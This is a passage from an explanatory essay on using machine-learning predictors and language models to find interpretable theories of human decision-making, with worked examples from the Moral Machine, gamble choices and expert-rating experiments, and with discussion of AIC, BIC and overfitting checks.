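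Researchers must also decide which considerations are relevant, and people disagree about some of them, such as whether a patient's age should affect her priority for a transplant. Haas and colleagues count this moral pluralism among the main difficulties for such tests. Researchers can partly avoid it by starting with details that almost nobody considers relevant, such as the order of the names, and by checking whether a model consistently applies the standard it states.

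People's verdicts can also depend on irrelevant details. If doctors tended to favour patients they had met, a model that predicted the doctors' decisions perfectly would favour those patients too, but a morally competent model would not. In such cases, no model can both match people's verdicts and reach its own for relevant reasons.

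## Using a predictor to find an explanation

Defenders of predictive models can accept that Centaur explains nothing and still think it useful for building theories. Psychologists can use a good predictor to learn which human choices are predictable, and therefore which of a theory's failures they could hope to fix.

### Errors a theory could have avoided

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, turned this idea into a procedure:

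1. Train a flexible predictor, such as a neural network, on a very large set of choices.
2. Fit a simple theory, whose parts researchers can interpret, to the same choices.
3. Find the problems on which the theory differs most from the predictor, and work out what they have in common.
4. Revise the theory to cover them, and repeat until the two predict about equally well.

Comparing a theory directly with people's choices can make a correct theory look wrong, because those choices vary by chance. If ten shoppers are each equally likely to take either of two products, at least seven will take the same one about a third of the time. A theory that correctly predicted 50 per cent would then seem wrong by at least 20 percentage points. Among thousands of problems, the largest apparent errors will mostly be accidents of this kind. A predictor trained on many similar problems smooths out these accidents,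 so it is a better guide to where the theory fails once its own errors are smaller than the noise in the data.

Agrawal and colleagues tried the procedure on about 15 million decisions from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people choose which of two groups a driverless car should hit. Their theory gave each kind of person or animal a value, and penalised a group if saving it required the car to swerve or if the group was crossing illegally.

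The theory's largest disagreement with the data was probably due to a fault in the data. In one dilemma, 99.4 per cent of 649 people had apparently chosen to kill four humans instead of a dog and three cats. The theory predicted 11.5 per cent and the network 16.8. In 44 similar dilemmas, the figure was never above 25.5 per cent.

Comparing the theory with the network revealed a fault in the theory. Some dilemmas set a human crossing illegally in the car's path against an animal crossing legally in the other lane. In one of these, the theory predicted that 70 per cent of people would let the human die, whereas the network predicted 27 per cent and the true figure was 30 per cent. The theory's two penalties had together outweighed the difference in value between a human and an animal. The team added rules, including one that favoured humans over animals, and went through four rounds of revision.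 The theory's accuracy rose from 75.6 to 76.8 per cent, the same as the network's.

They then ran preregistered experiments, publishing their predictions before collecting the data, to test three effects they had found. For example, the revised theory had needed an exception for criminals. In the new experiment, people choosing between a human and a dog saved criminals at rates 11 to 28 per cent lower than other humans. This is good evidence that the effect is real. But the new data were also choices, so they don't show that people reach their decisions by adding up values and penalties.

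### Relaxing a theory's assumptions

Joshua Peterson and colleagues took a related approach to gambles in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021). They collected choices on thousands of pairs of gambles and trained networks that were constrained to fit an existing theory but could learn its details, such as how much each amount of money is worth to people. They then relaxed the theory's assumptions step by step, for example by letting the value of one gamble depend on what the other offered. They arrived at a readable model that mixes different ways of valuing money and treating probabilities, depending on the problem.

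The evidence for this model was also how well it predicted choices, and later work showed a weakness in that evidence. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* found that the online participants' choices were unusually close to fifty-fifty even when one gamble was clearly better. The participants may have answered more randomly than people do in a laboratory, so a theory that fits their choices closely may partly describe careless answering.

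### The choices that a two-step rule missed

Binz and colleagues presented a case study of how Centaur could guide the search for theories. Regret minimisation normally requires a large dataset for each task, but Centaur can serve as the predictor even for small experiments. They used Hilbig and Moshagen's experiment on products and expert ratings, which had only 79 participants.

They compared models by the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

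AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters fitted to the data, and L is the probability that the model, at its best settings, gives to all the observed choices together. Lower scores are better. The second term is twice the negative log-likelihood, summed over the choices instead of averaged. Each extra parameter adds 2 points, so it improves the score only if it reduces the summed negative log-likelihood by more than 1.

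This penalty matters in small experiments but not in huge ones. Over 15 million decisions, improving the average loss by 0.001 lowers the AIC by 30,000 points, whereas 3,000 extra parameters raise it by 6,000. This is why a network with over 3,000 parameters had a better AIC than a theory with 22 in the Moral Machine study.

The Centaur team first had DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, explain the participants' choices. One of its explanations was a two-step rule: choose the product with more positive ratings, and if there is a tie, follow the best expert. The team wrote this as a formula and found that it fitted better than counting, weighting or following the best expert alone. Its AIC was 181.7, much worse than Centaur's 72.5 (lower is better).

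The team then inspected the ten choices on which Centaur's advantage was greatest. The six they published come from two pairs of products, 1001 against 0111 and 1000 against 0110, where the first digit is the best expert's rating. Each time, the participant sided with the best expert against the majority. The team therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of counting and following the best expert, with weights that could differ between people. This mixture had an AIC of 71.7, slightly better than Centaur's.

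The near-tie with Centaur is less impressive than it looks. The team fitted the mixture to each participant's choices and scored it on the same choices, whereas Centaur had not trained on these participants. The revision was also based on those choices. AIC adjusts for the number of parameters in the final formula, but not for the other rules that the researchers considered.

The team concluded that people combine heuristics instead of weighting the ratings. This doesn't follow, because combining the heuristics is a way of weighting the ratings. In the formula, following the best expert means giving the ratings weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and counting means giving all four a weight of 1. Averaging the two sets produces another set of weights. If a shopper relies 90 per cent on the best expert and 10 per cent on counting, her weights are 1, 0.55, 0.325 and 0.2125.

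The weighted strategy that lost to the mixture used the experts' raw accuracies, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, without subtracting chance. It also used the same weights for every participant. The result suggests that some people rely on the best expert much more than those accuracies imply, but it doesn't show that they use two heuristics.

### Three formulas for the same choices

Other teams have automated the search. In *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025), Binz, Rmus and colleagues gave another reasoning model, Qwen3, the code for a formula and the choices that Centaur predicted better than the formula did, and had it revise the code five times. They ran this 30 times, starting from each of the three standard strategies in turn. The final formulas had an average AIC of 80.7. The best reached 71.73 and, like several others, gave extra weight to the best expert. Picking the best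 of 30 attempts makes the method look better than it is, and AIC doesn't correct for that either.

In *Generating Computational Cognitive Models using Large Language Models*, Rmus, Jagadish and colleagues (2025) searched for theories without using Centaur. They gave a language model a description of the task and some participants' data, and it wrote three candidate theories as short programs. Software fitted these to other participants' data and returned the best one to the language model for the next round. After ten rounds, the team tested the best program on a third group of participants.

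For the product experiment, the winning program multiplied each expert's accuracy by a discount that grew with each step down the list. The team measured fit by the Bayesian information criterion, which is like AIC but adds ln n points per parameter, where n is the number of choices. The program scored 39.4, against 52.0 for the best earlier model, which fits a separate weight for each expert. With 96 choices, each parameter adds about 4.6 points, so most of the program's lead probably comes from having fewer parameters rather than from predicting choices better.

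In *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) arrived at a third formula, which weights each expert by their accuracy raised to a power. A power near 0 makes the weights nearly equal, and a large power gives the most accurate expert most of the weight.

These formulas describe different calculations but can produce almost the same weights. The settings in this example are illustrative, and the best expert's weight is always 1:

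| Formula | Setting | Second expert | Third expert | Fourth expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of two heuristics | 90% best expert | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Discount down the list | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Power of the accuracy | 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

With these settings, all three favour the same product in each of the 120 possible pairs. A researcher could separate them by changing the four experts' accuracies to, say, 90, 89, 88 and 87 per cent. The power formula would then make the weights nearly equal and favour 0101 over 1000. The other two would still favour 1000, because they depend largely on the experts' order.

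Jagadish and colleagues varied the accuracies as well as the products. In their system, language models design an experiment for which two theories make different predictions, recruit people online, and replace the theory that does worse. The system ran ten experiments, with 25 people in each. It found the power formula by the second of five rounds and kept it through the rest. The formula's typical error in predicting the share of people who chose a product was about 10 percentage points. A rival theory, in which people switch between following the best expert and weighting, had a typical error of 22 points.

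This is much stronger evidence than a matching AIC, because the formula held up on new problems designed to expose its faults. The result counts against the idea that people switch between strategies. But Jagadish and colleagues treated the power formula as analogous to the formulas the other teams found, and did not test the formulas against each other.

Their preregistered follow-up used ratings on a scale instead of simple approvals and tested a different theory, that an extra point matters less when a rating is already high. As predicted, people preferred an advantage of 1 over 0 to one of 5 over 4 in 58 per cent of choices. A second prediction was that the same differences between products would matter less if all the ratings were higher. The evidence for this was weaker, as the preferred option's share fell only from 77.4 to 74.5 per cent (one-sided p = 0.036).

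All these teams judged their formulas against people's choices. Recording which ratings people look up, as in the experiments with hidden boxes, would help test whether people actually compute a weighted sum.

### Two places for the same effect

A memory experiment that Rmus and colleagues also analysed shows why such evidence matters. People learned by trial and error which response went with each of three or six items, and they learned more slowly with six. The standard model combines gradual learning from reward with a fast but limited working memory, and it attributes the slower learning to people relying less on working memory when there is more to remember. The language model's program instead accounts for it by changing the speed of gradual learning.

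The program fitted slightly better (267 against 275) and reproduced people's learning curves reasonably well when the team ran it on its own. But both models predict slower learning with six items, so we can't tell from that pattern which process slows down. Rmus and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the brain responds less to unexpected rewards when people have less to remember, which is consistent with the program, but they did not test this themselves.

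### Networks small enough to understand

Researchers can also make the predictor itself simple enough to interpret. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) used networks that carry only one to four numbers from each trial to the next. These networks often predicted behaviour better than classical cognitive models.

When a model stores only one number, a researcher can plot how much each outcome changes that number against its current value. The Rescorla–Wagner learner from the slot-machine game moves its estimate halfway to 1 after every payout. An estimate of 0.5 rises by 0.25 and an estimate of 0.75 rises by 0.125, so the plot is a straight line. If a network trained on a person's choices produced a curve instead, its shape would suggest how to revise the Rescorla–Wagner formula.

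Such a plot can fully explain the network, but it is still a hypothesis about the person, based on choices. Another network could store the number in a different form and make identical predictions, as in Anderson's argument about mental images.

### Checks on programs that fit too well

Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) object in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* that researchers have judged automatically written theories mainly by how well they fit the data. A program can fit well for the wrong reason, for example by predicting a choice from an outcome the participant saw only afterwards. Their system alters the later part of a participant's record and rejects any program whose predictions for the earlier part change.

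They also check whether a program's fitted parameters correlate with psychological measures of the same people that are independent of their choices in the task. These correlations were less consistent without the test for cheating and similar checks.

A correlation like this suggests that a parameter measures something real about a person, but not that she does the calculation that uses it. For example, the discount and the power in the formulas for shoppers both measure how heavily someone relies on the best expert. If that reliance correlated with another trait, both parameters probably would too, even though at most one of the formulas could describe how she decides.
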